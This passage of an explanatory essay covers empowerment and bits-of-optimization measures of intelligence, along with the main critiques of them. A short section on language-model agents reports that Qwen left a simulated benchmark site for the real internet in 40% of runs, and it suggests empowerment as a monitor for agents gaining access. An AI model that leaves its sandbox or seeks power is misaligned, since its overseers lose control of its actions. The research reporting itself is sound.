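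For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to estimate a lower bound. Ji and colleagues replace fixed action sequences with "skills", which are policies that react to what the agent sees. The agent picks a skill at random and carries it out, and a classifier then tries to identify the skill from the starting state and a later one. If $p(z)$ is the probability of picking skill $z$ and $q(z \mid s_0, s_+)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to it afterwards, the average of

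$$\log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}$$

can't exceed the true mutual information. With eight equally likely skills, a classifier that always identifies the right one with certainty gives 3 bits. One that always gives the right skill a probability of ½ gives log₂(½ ÷ ⅛), or 2 bits. The estimate may be too low because the classifier is poor or because the agent hasn't learned enough skills. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) also uses skills, but estimates the information from a fixed set of recorded behavior.

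### The effect of the horizon and the senses

Empowerment depends heavily on the number of steps considered. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. The one-step figure reflects only the walls next to the agent, so the middle of a tiny room can score as high as an open field. With ten steps, cells closer on average to the rest of the maze tended to score higher. Salge and colleagues note that with a hundred steps the agent could reach every cell from anywhere, so all 100 cells would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

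Too much sensing also removes the differences between places. If the agent could sense every action it had ever taken, each action sequence would produce a different reading. Ten-step empowerment would then be 23.2 bits everywhere, even in a corner. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing or all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

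Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of sensing by adding a box to the open grid, where five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits. If the agent can't move the box, the box blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls to as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, the agent can end up in the same position with the box in different places, and empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

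### What maximizing empowerment produces

In an early experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to evolve an agent's sensor. The agent lived on a grid with a source whose signal weakened with distance, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 sampling points had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the layout of these points and kept the layouts that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point. They ran the algorithm at least ten times for each starting position, with 1,000 generations per run.

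For an agent starting at the source, the best layout gave 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, so the agent could control the sensor's full range. Twenty cells away in both directions, the best layout gave 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven distinguishable results. Near the source, the evolved sensors roughly indicated the agent's position relative to it, and farther away they indicated the source's direction. Both kinds of sensor would help an agent find its way, although the algorithm had no instruction to make navigation easier.

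An agent can also use empowerment to guide its behavior by seeking states where empowerment is high. Salge and colleagues list balancing a pole among the problems this approach has solved. One limit they point out is that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options.

Ji and colleagues applied empowerment to Crafter, a survival game in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. They trained one policy to reach states with high estimated empowerment and another to carry out skills from there. After a billion steps of training without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier method that used no outside reward unlocked about 5.5. The agent gathered wood, made tools and avoided or killed zombies, and early in training it built shelters from plants and crafting tables.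 An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

These results depended on a human choice about what counts as influence. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment in Crafter only over the agent's inventory, because they didn't want to credit skills such as lowering the agent's own health. In another environment, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered all 42 variables, including its joints and position, but when empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and kicked it in different directions.

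### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested whether empowerment could measure an AI agent's ability without anyone having to write goals and score the results. They estimated effective empowerment, the information that an agent's action in a given state provides about a later state, from records of its behavior. Since many different texts can describe the same state, a neural network first converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. In simple games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly, the rank correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order.)

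They then tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. In three of its four domains, the rank correlation between empowerment and average reward was 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, and Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices, not getting to the right page. Across all the domains pooled together, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for measures that reward varied behavior. With only four models, even the high correlations within domains are weak evidence.

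On τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help customers, Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen model. On airline tasks, larger models had both higher empowerment and higher rewards. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, which counted as influence in the estimate. In WebArena's Reddit domain, Qwen scored high partly because in 40% of its runs it left the simulated site for the real internet.

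Effective empowerment probably tracked success because the agents had many different goals, which the estimator didn't see. A capable agent in the same state then acts differently depending on its goal and ends up in different places. If it had one fixed goal and always took the best action for it, it would score zero. Song and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason, which is that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward if the rewards are spread evenly over the possible states.

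Empowerment might also help people monitor agents. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure comes from error in the approximation. A monitor could therefore flag the moment when an agent gains access to something important, without being given a list of such moments in advance.

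### Assistants that empower their users

An AI system that maximized its own empowerment would seek power, but an assistant could instead try to increase its user's. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the programmer. They picked a starting point in each sample program and found the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability (at least about 80% in their simulations). They then trained the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop.

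Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with another language model simulating the programmer. In one comparison, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with the assistant trained in this way and 7.0% with the best alternative. The gains varied widely, and in the weakest case the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference of about one standard error.

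In a double-blind study, 18 people tried this assistant and an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Fourteen of them (78%) expected to enjoy the trained one more. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the text they accepted.

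These results are encouraging for the assistant, but they are only indirect evidence for empowerment as a measure. The training relied on how unpredictable the programmer's next words were, which is a rough upper bound on effective empowerment. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name may be very hard to predict but make no difference to how the program runs.

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximized the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user's reward fell on average.

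### Options that don't matter

An obvious objection to counting options is that most differences between outcomes are trivial. Suppose an agent can set a lever anywhere along one meter. It has about 10 bits of empowerment if its sensor distinguishes millimeters, and about 20 if the sensor distinguishes micrometers. With perfect precision and no noise, its empowerment is infinite, even if the lever isn't connected to anything.

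Klyubin and colleagues were aware of this problem. They ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, and answer that it depends on what the agent senses. If the agent senses only which page is open, the two actions count as one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that anyone comparing systems should use the same resolution for all of them and report it. This makes the figures finite and comparable, but someone still has to decide which differences matter, as Ji and colleagues did when they chose the ball over the ant's joints. A measure meant to work for any goal then depends on a judgment about which goals are worth having.

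Even options that matter aren't equally valuable. Song and colleagues give the example of a job seeker, who may be better off with one strong offer than with several poor ones. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that if an agent faces an unknown reward drawn from a distribution that favors no direction, its potential empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to that reward. But the paper also proves that in continuous settings, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give the agent almost no help with a particular reward.

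### Options the agent can't find, and options it was given

Potential empowerment also ignores whether the agent knows which action to take. In the example where the outcome depends on whether the agent's choice matches a hidden bit, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment because it can produce either of two outcomes whatever the bit's value. But if it can't see the bit, it has no real control over which outcome occurs. Likewise, an agent at the password-protected channel would have a million bits of potential empowerment even if it didn't know the password.

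The formal remedy is to calculate empowerment from what the agent can tell about its situation. Salge and colleagues distinguish agents that know nothing, something, or everything about the current state. Average empowerment can't fall as the agent moves from one case to the next, and for the hidden bit it rises from 0 to 1. This accounts for missing information but not for missing skill. A beginner and a grandmaster see the same chessboard and have the same legal moves, so their potential empowerment is the same. The learned estimates handle differences in skill better because they count only skills that an agent has learned to carry out.

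The last objection is that empowerment credits an agent for its body and surroundings. When an agent walks from a corner to a cell away from all the walls, its empowerment rises from 1.58 to 2.32 bits, but it becomes no more capable. The idiot king's power likewise comes from his position. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to measure how well an agent's sensors and means of acting fit its environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy.

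Potential empowerment is therefore useful for comparing positions, but not for comparing the minds of agents in the same position. Two agents with the same body, surroundings and information have the same potential empowerment by definition, so any difference in their ability can appear only in what they actually do.

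## The objection that bits do not measure difficulty or skill

The tail measure scores what agents do but ignores how they do it, which its critics see as its main fault. The score depends on how small a target is, and they argue that a target's size doesn't measure how difficult it was to hit or how much skill it took.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg raised this objection in 2008, soon after Yudkowsky proposed the measure. A tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little or deceptive structure.

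Two test problems in the software package moptipy illustrate this. In OneMax, a program submits a string of zeros and ones and is scored by the number of ones in it, so the best string is all ones. The "trap" problem is the same except that all zeros gets the top score and all ones gets the bottom score.

Solving OneMax with 1,000-digit strings is worth 1,000 bits on the tail measure, yet a program can do it in about 1,000 tries by flipping one digit at a time and keeping each change that raises the score. Solving the trap with 60-digit strings is worth only 60 bits, but the same program will almost always climb toward all ones and get stuck one digit short. Random guessing would take about 10<sup>18</sup> tries. The string where the climber gets stuck is already worth 54 bits, so the hard part of the problem counts for only six bits on the tail measure.

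The philosopher Toby Ord compared two tasks that each require a program to output ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. This task is much harder, but Ord assumes that millions of times as many strings would qualify, so success scores less. The difference is small, because making a target a million times larger lowers the score by only about 20 bits.

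A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* made the same point with arithmetic and logic. Finding what to add to one number to reach a given total takes one subtraction, while finding the combination of true and false values that makes a complicated logical formula true can be extremely hard. We can set up the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. The tail measure would then rate a calculator as highly as a machine that could solve any logic problem of this kind.

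### Changing the score without changing the task

Enlarging the space of options can raise the score even if the task stays the same. Armstrong, crediting Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, describes an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers lower ones, so it prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty. Tyler's example was finding the smallest prime number above a million. Raising the limit on candidates from a billion to a trillion leaves the answer at 1,000,003 but increases the score from about 30 bits to about 40.

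The opposite happens if an agent prefers higher numbers and can name any whole number. Any number it names, even a million, scores zero because practically all the alternatives are better.

A defender could reply that the printer example uses a poor baseline. If the printer would rarely have produced a number longer than ten digits without the agent, allowing twenty digits hardly changes the score. This seems right, but it makes the score depend on facts about the printer that have nothing to do with the agent's ability.

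An easy goal also limits the score. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads the next time someone flips it. Chance would satisfy this goal about half the time, so the AI can't score more than about one bit. It could vaporize the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked, and its score would still not exceed that limit.

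Goals that are too hard cause a similar problem. Armstrong compares an AI whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical AI whose goal is to write one in the Andromeda galaxy. The second AI scores lower because it can't get there, although it is plausibly more dangerous.

Scoring plans instead of outcomes, as Yudkowsky suggests, would help in both cases. Very few plans make heads as unlikely as the coin-vaporizing plan does, so that plan would score far more than one bit. A serious attempt to reach Andromeda would also score well, even if it failed. But scoring plans would require choosing a baseline for them and estimating each plan's chances of success.

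### Optimization and impressiveness

Yudkowsky mainly replies that these objections confuse optimization with how impressive a solution seems to people. *Measuring Optimization Power* argues that we give little credit for solutions we can find without noticeable effort, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find them. We also credit a program's author only once, however many problems the program solves. Deep Blue's programmers only had to write it once, but Deep Blue had to optimize each game separately. Kosoy's measure, which can't exceed the length of an agent's program, is closer to this way of giving credit.

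Yudkowsky would compare Deep Blue with Kasparov, and Deep Blue's programmers with natural selection. A programmer much better than any human might find Deep Blue trivial to write, but the program would play just as well. Researchers have written a program that plays checkers perfectly, and Yudkowsky considers it the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. He rejects the idea that a task with a simple, mechanical solution requires no optimization, which would imply that checkers no longer requires any and that chess would require none from a sufficiently intelligent mind.

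This is a good answer if we want to predict results, since Deep Blue beats its opponents no matter how easy it was to write, but it is less convincing for Ord's example. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied to Ord that the pattern looks easy only to a mind that sees the short program for producing it. Another mind might miss the program but find it easy to sing MP3 files. If we could only submit random strings to a black box that accepts or rejects them, the pattern would be harder to find than a song.

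Another commenter answered that this is true only if the box outputs nothing but yes or no. If it instead gave the number of neighboring pairs of digits that match, a program could test each pair by flipping every digit to the right of the boundary between them. This changes only whether that pair matches, so the program could keep the flip if the count rises. It would need about ten million tries instead of around 2<sup>9,999,999</sup>. Grading strings by pleasantness would help much less, because nearly all random strings are noise. With the match count, a simple search can find the pattern quickly without knowing the answer in advance, so the pattern isn't easy only because people can see the answer.

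Yudkowsky accepts that some spaces are easier to search than others, but argues that a space has no absolute level of easiness except relative to random selection. On a smooth slope, natural selection takes small steps, while a person can use calculus to jump ahead, and it isn't clear which of them shows how easy the slope is. One reader suggested translating hard spaces into easy ones and then comparing the targets' sizes. Legg replied that sorting the options from best to worst would make any problem trivial, but whoever did the sorting would already have solved it.

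A later reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. Power is the effect a mind has on the world, regardless of how it searches for solutions. Effort is roughly the number of steps in the search multiplied by the resources each step takes, so it depends heavily on the searcher. On this view, the tail measure captures power, while Legg and Ord are asking about effort.

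However, Yudkowsky introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind. Legg pointed out that very simple algorithms on modest hardware can get enormous scores without being powerful minds in any reasonable sense. Armstrong accepted that such an algorithm has immense optimization power, but added that this power would fall almost to zero if competent opponents tried to stop it. Distinguishing power from effort therefore lets the measure still describe results, but we can then infer little from a high score on one task about what the system could do in another.

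### Charging for time and trials

Tyler also objected that the measure ignores the resources used to find a solution. If trials use no resources, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which checks every option.

Armstrong replied that the measure already accounts for the resources a system uses, because a slow system achieves less. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if it spends that year on an exhaustive search that doesn't finish. Tyler conceded that this particular objection was largely ineffective, but added that the limits on resources still have to be specified, because otherwise the same search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. For example, a computer that checks a billion random candidates per second will find something worth about 39 bits in ten minutes and about 58 bits in ten years. Armstrong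 responded that the score belongs to the whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to the algorithm alone.

Each additional bit doubles the number of random trials required, so exhaustive search can achieve only a limited number of bits before any realistic deadline. But a deadline doesn't rule out Ord's example, because a program can print ten million zeros in a fraction of a second.

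In MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's essay, Richard Kennaway suggested measuring bits per second instead but immediately saw a problem. The rate would be proportional to the speed of the computer, and making a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

Dividing by the resources used, as in Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, has a similar defect. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Random search would need about a trillion times as many trials to reach 80 bits as to reach 40.

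Robin Hanson recommended a production function, which describes a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. Yudkowsky doubted that this would give a general measure, because resources such as a person's memories don't come in interchangeable units. We could value them at market prices, but those prices come from the human economy, so we couldn't use them to judge how intelligent that economy is. Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and thought we might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

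### Why an average needs weights

If we can't learn much about skill from a single task, the natural alternative is to average performance over many tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that it is more natural to speak of optimized performance on several problems than on one. Ord then asked which problems to include, since the "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out including all of them.

A small example shows how these theorems work. Three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, all eight ways of filling them are equally likely, and you want to find a 1. If you open the first box and find a 0, four possibilities remain, and the second and third boxes each contain a 1 in two of them. You have learned nothing about which box to open next, so every rule for choosing it works equally well on average.

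Wolpert and Macready proved the general version in 1997. Averaged equally over all possible ways of assigning scores to options, every search algorithm does as well as random search, provided that neither checks the same option twice. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) explains that for any algorithm that exploits some kind of structure, there are deceptive problems that mislead it. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) notes that an algorithm that deliberately moves toward worse scores therefore does as well on average as one that moves toward better ones.

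Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give the exact condition for this, which Igel and Toussaint had proved. All algorithms perform equally well if and only if rearranging the same scores among the options never makes a problem more or less likely. In that case, if a space has $N$ options and $m$ of them are best, any search takes an average of

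$$\frac{N+1}{m+1}$$

tries to find one. With eight options and one best, the average is 4.5 tries.

Bits are therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty when the space has no structure to exploit, because each additional bit then roughly doubles the expected number of tries for any searcher, however clever. Legg told Yudkowsky that only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorem could deny the objection. Real problems usually do have structure, and according to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, evolution almost certainly exploits the structure of its own search space. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds for problems defined over the real numbers.

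If we count all problems equally, average performance can't distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one, so we have to give some problems more weight than others. We also need a reason to prefer a particular weighting, because unequal weights don't automatically favor good algorithms. Wolpert points out that if we compare two algorithms over all possible weightings, instead of all possible problems, we get another no-free-lunch theorem.

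### Universal intelligence

Legg's preferred weighting favors simple problems. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turn the definition that MIRI later borrowed, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

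Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

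Suppose one agent gets the full reward in an environment that takes 30 bits to describe and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about one billionth. Another agent that gets half the reward in a single 10-bit environment scores about 0.0005, roughly 500,000 times as much. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is fairly complex and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter show that it would rank below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one.

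They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle when they count 10 as the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, even though a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

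How simple a problem is to describe also differs from how easy it is to solve. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The opposite case is a "needle in a haystack" problem, where one option scores 1 and all the others score 0. With a million options, describing the problem takes only about 20 bits for the needle's position, plus a constant, but finding the needle takes about 500,000 tries on average.

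Everitt and colleagues prove that, because of such problems, weighting search problems by simplicity gives good algorithms only a limited advantage. As the space grows, any algorithm still has to check, on average, at least some fixed fraction of it to find the best option. They add that this fraction may be tiny, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

A more serious difficulty is that program lengths depend on the programming language, as they do in Kosoy's measure. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a "reference machine", and they expect program lengths to differ little between reasonable machines. But the formula uses program length as an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. We could even design a machine on which the program for chess is one bit long. Chess would then have half of all the possible weight, and if Deep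 Blue won every game, no agent that always lost at chess could outrank it, however good that agent was at everything else.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine. Some choices are still more convenient than others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that symmetric weights give an agent that acts at random a score of exactly ½, a natural reference point.

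Like Kosoy's measure, the formula cannot be computed exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test. Tyler thought Legg's approach was much more reasonable than counting bits of optimization.

### Measuring the problem instead of the solver

We could also measure difficulty directly. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, define the difficulty of a problem as

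$$D = \min_p \,\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\},$$

where $p$ is a program that solves the problem, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. The minimum is over all programs that solve the problem.

A program must also print a certificate, a proof that its answer is correct. Without this requirement, every problem with a short answer would count as easy. For instance, the expression $3x^2 + x$ reaches its highest value between −1 and 1 at $x = 1$, so the program "print 1" gives the right answer without solving the problem. The certificate has to show that no other point in that range gives a higher value, which takes about ten lines of calculus.

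The definition adds length and time because a program can often trade one for the other. If there are $N$ options, a short program can check them all, which takes about $N$ steps and adds about $\log_2 N$ to the difficulty. Or the program can contain the answer, which typically takes about $\log_2 N$ bits of length. The difficulty is therefore at most about $\log_2 N$, plus a constant and whatever listing the options adds. The tail measure also gives $\log_2 N$ for reaching the single best of $N$ equally likely options, so it is a rough upper limit on difficulty.

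Ord's pattern is far below this limit. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits could print ten million zeros along with a certificate, and the ten million steps would add only about 23 bits. The total is a tiny fraction of 9,999,999. Printing 0 is also about equally easy on a ten-digit and a twenty-digit printer. But the definition can't be applied to the song unless someone can state formally what makes a song pleasant.

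This measure describes the problem, not the solver, so its value is the same whether a system found the answer itself or received it from a designer. Alpcan and colleagues also leave open how to estimate difficulty in practice and how to account for computing resources such as parallel processors. For an easy problem like Ord's pattern, the choice of reference machine, which they regard as inessential, could change the figure by as much as the difficulty itself.

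## Disagreement over the baseline and the goal

Reasonable people can choose different baselines and goals, and the choice can change a single event's score from over a hundred bits to practically zero. Many disputes about measuring optimization are about how to choose the baseline and goal, and whether any facts determine the right choice.

### Taking the optimizer out of the world

Armstrong noticed that the obvious baseline, what would have happened without the optimizer, is harder to define than it sounds. Suppose a system steers the eight-state world to X6, and that the eight states would be equally likely if the system didn't exist. A complete description of the world includes whether the system exists, so the baseline covers the eight worlds without the system. The world the system actually produced contains the system, so its baseline probability is zero. To get a score of 2 bits,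 we have to match each world that contains the system with one that doesn't, and treat the two as the same outcome.

Armstrong couldn't say exactly what "the same apart from the system" means. A powerful system may change almost everything, so the matched worlds could differ in countless details. Some matches also involve impossible worlds. If a system always produces X6, a world that contains it can't be in state X0.

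Armstrong's tentative solution was coarse-graining, grouping detailed states together and ignoring the differences within each group. If the only groups are "the room is tidy" and "the room is untidy", it doesn't matter whether there is a cleaning robot in the corner. This works for many goals, but not for goals that concern the optimizer itself. If a system's goal is to keep existing, no world without it satisfies that goal, so its score is infinite however little it does. If we instead compared it with a world in which it exists but does nothing, its score would be finite and often small, since most machines last for a while without doing anything.

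Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), uses this case to question the baseline. Suppose there are ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport on time. Random turns would succeed once in 59,049 tries, so the friend's driving scores 15.8 bits against a baseline of random turns. But the visitor doesn't expect the friend to turn at random. If the baseline is instead the visitor's own beliefs, and they give a 95% chance of arriving on time, the score is only 0.07 bits.

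To get 15.8 bits, the visitor has to forget the friend's skill while remembering everything else, such as the layout of the streets and the location of the airport. Demski accepts that how to do this is often clear but doubts that there is a general method. A general method would probably need an "agency detector" to determine what to forget. The measure could then be used to confirm that something is an optimizer, but not to find optimizers.

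The score also depends on which of the driver's abilities we leave out of the baseline. A friend who turns at random still stays in lane and stops at red lights. If we leave out those abilities too, the car crashes almost immediately, and reaching the airport scores far more than 15.8 bits. Discussing a child who struggles to pick up an object, one of Demski's readers made the related point that an adult would do even worse if they had to choose the angle of every joint or the timing of every nerve signal.

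Another reader defended the baseline by arguing that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of suburban houses is surprised, and the baseline is what they believed a minute earlier. To judge a friend's competence, we can imagine what a typical person would do in the same situation. Both comparisons make sense, but they use different baselines. If a typical driver without a map would reach the airport on time one time in four, the friend's score is 2 bits instead of 15.8.

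The same reader suggested that the average over every path the system could take would be a more natural baseline, and credited the idea to Flint. Demski disagreed with this interpretation, because Flint studies where a whole system tends to go and never compares it with a world without the optimizer. Demski also had reservations about Flint's approach because it suits lasting goals, such as being president, better than one-time goals, such as becoming president in 2030, and because it relies on disturbances that may never happen. The reader's version also requires someone to choose how to weight the paths, which amounts to choosing a baseline.

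### Using honest beliefs instead

Demski proposed a test in which Alice can use all her actual beliefs, including her belief that Bob is competent. She regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if, after learning what he chose, she would choose the same thing to achieve that goal herself. If Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she would give the same answer he did. Similarly, if the visitor had to drive to the airport, they would copy the friend's turns.

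This test gives a yes or no, not a number of bits. Demski hoped to get at least a partial ranking from it. If Alice would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but wouldn't follow Bob after hearing Carol's, then she trusts Carol more. A reader showed that such rankings aren't always transitive. Suppose Alice has to guess a hidden coin flip. Adviser Z is right 99% of the time, adviser Y is right 75% of the time, and adviser X reveals only whether Z is wrong. Alice would follow Z after hearing Y, and Y after hearing X. But if X revealed that Z was wrong, she would do the opposite of what Z recommends.

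Another reader pointed out that a strong chess player wouldn't copy a weaker player's moves, and so wouldn't recognize the weaker player as an agent. Demski replied that an observer can adopt a more limited point of view, with less time, memory or information. This seems reasonable, but deciding how limited to make the observer is much like choosing a baseline.

### Does the score describe the world or the observer?

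If the baseline is a set of beliefs, the score seems to describe whoever holds them. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised several cases that make this troubling. In one, a person can press a button that produces the best possible world or a button that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores far more bits. The reader also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score may mostly reflect where they are.

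A realistic baseline accounts for some of this. Suppose people who make no effort over dinner end up with a taco one night in eight in Berkeley and one night in a million in the desert. Getting a taco is then worth 3 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The reader answered that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem". To set the baseline, we have to know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

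Treating all outcomes as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem. Another reader imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If there are a million such broken outcomes, anything that prefers the first outcome scores about 20 bits even if it does nothing.

One objection was that a system stops counting as an optimizer once someone understands it. Altair replied that the surprise is calculated as if there were no optimizer. Another participant illustrated this with a robot that tidies a room. If the robot's owner thinks the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, the robot's success is worth 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change this figure, but learning about the room might. The score would fall to 1 bit if the owner discovered that a roommate tidies up half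 the time, and rise if the owner became surer that nobody else would tidy up.

The critics still objected that someone who knew everything would know that the robot tidies the room, so the untidy alternative exists only in the mind. The reply was that this would count against using counterfactuals to define anything. A controlled experiment can also replace the imagined world. Someone sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up again and records what happens without the robot.

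The experiment is a good answer because it bases the score on what rooms do rather than on what anyone believes, but it still leaves the experimenter some choices. If every trial is identical and nothing is random, the room without the robot is untidy every time and the robot's score is infinite. To get a finite score, the experimenter has to choose what varies between trials, such as who else is at home. Two experimenters who vary the same things in the same way should get about the same score, even if their beliefs differ.

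One participant preferred to drop probabilities and, like Daniel C, use the length of the shortest program that describes a system's state. This has the same drawback as entropy, since a disk wiped of valuable data has a very short description.

### One phrase, three scores

A famous example shows how much the baseline matters. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins considered the chance of typing a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, at random. The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 26 letters or a space. There are 27<sup>28</sup>, or about 10<sup>40</sup>, possible strings of that length, so producing this one is worth

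$$28 \times \log_2 27 \approx 133 \text{ bits.}$$

Dawkins also wrote a program that starts with a random string and makes many copies of it with occasional errors. The program keeps the copy that most resembles the line and repeats the process. It found the line within a few dozen generations. Suppose such a program succeeds in 99% of its runs.

| Baseline | Chance of producing the line | Bits |
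|---|---|---|
| One random string | 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | 133 |
| A billion billion random strings | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> | 73 |
| Cumulative selection | 99% | 0.01 |

A score of 133 bits is very strong evidence against a single attempt at random typing but no evidence against cumulative selection, which produces the line almost every time.

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who advocates intelligent design, used a quantity of the same form to argue that living things had a designer. An event has "specified complexity" if it fits a pattern that someone could describe without having seen the event, and if chance would almost never produce anything that fits. The number of bits is minus log₂ of the probability that chance would produce something that fits. If we treat the pattern as the target, this is the tail measure.

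Dembski set the threshold for inferring design at about 500 bits, or one chance in 10<sup>150</sup>. He based it on a generous estimate of how many physical events could have occurred in the history of the universe. Against a baseline of random typing, the line from *Hamlet* is too short to reach the threshold, but a given text of 105 characters would reach it.

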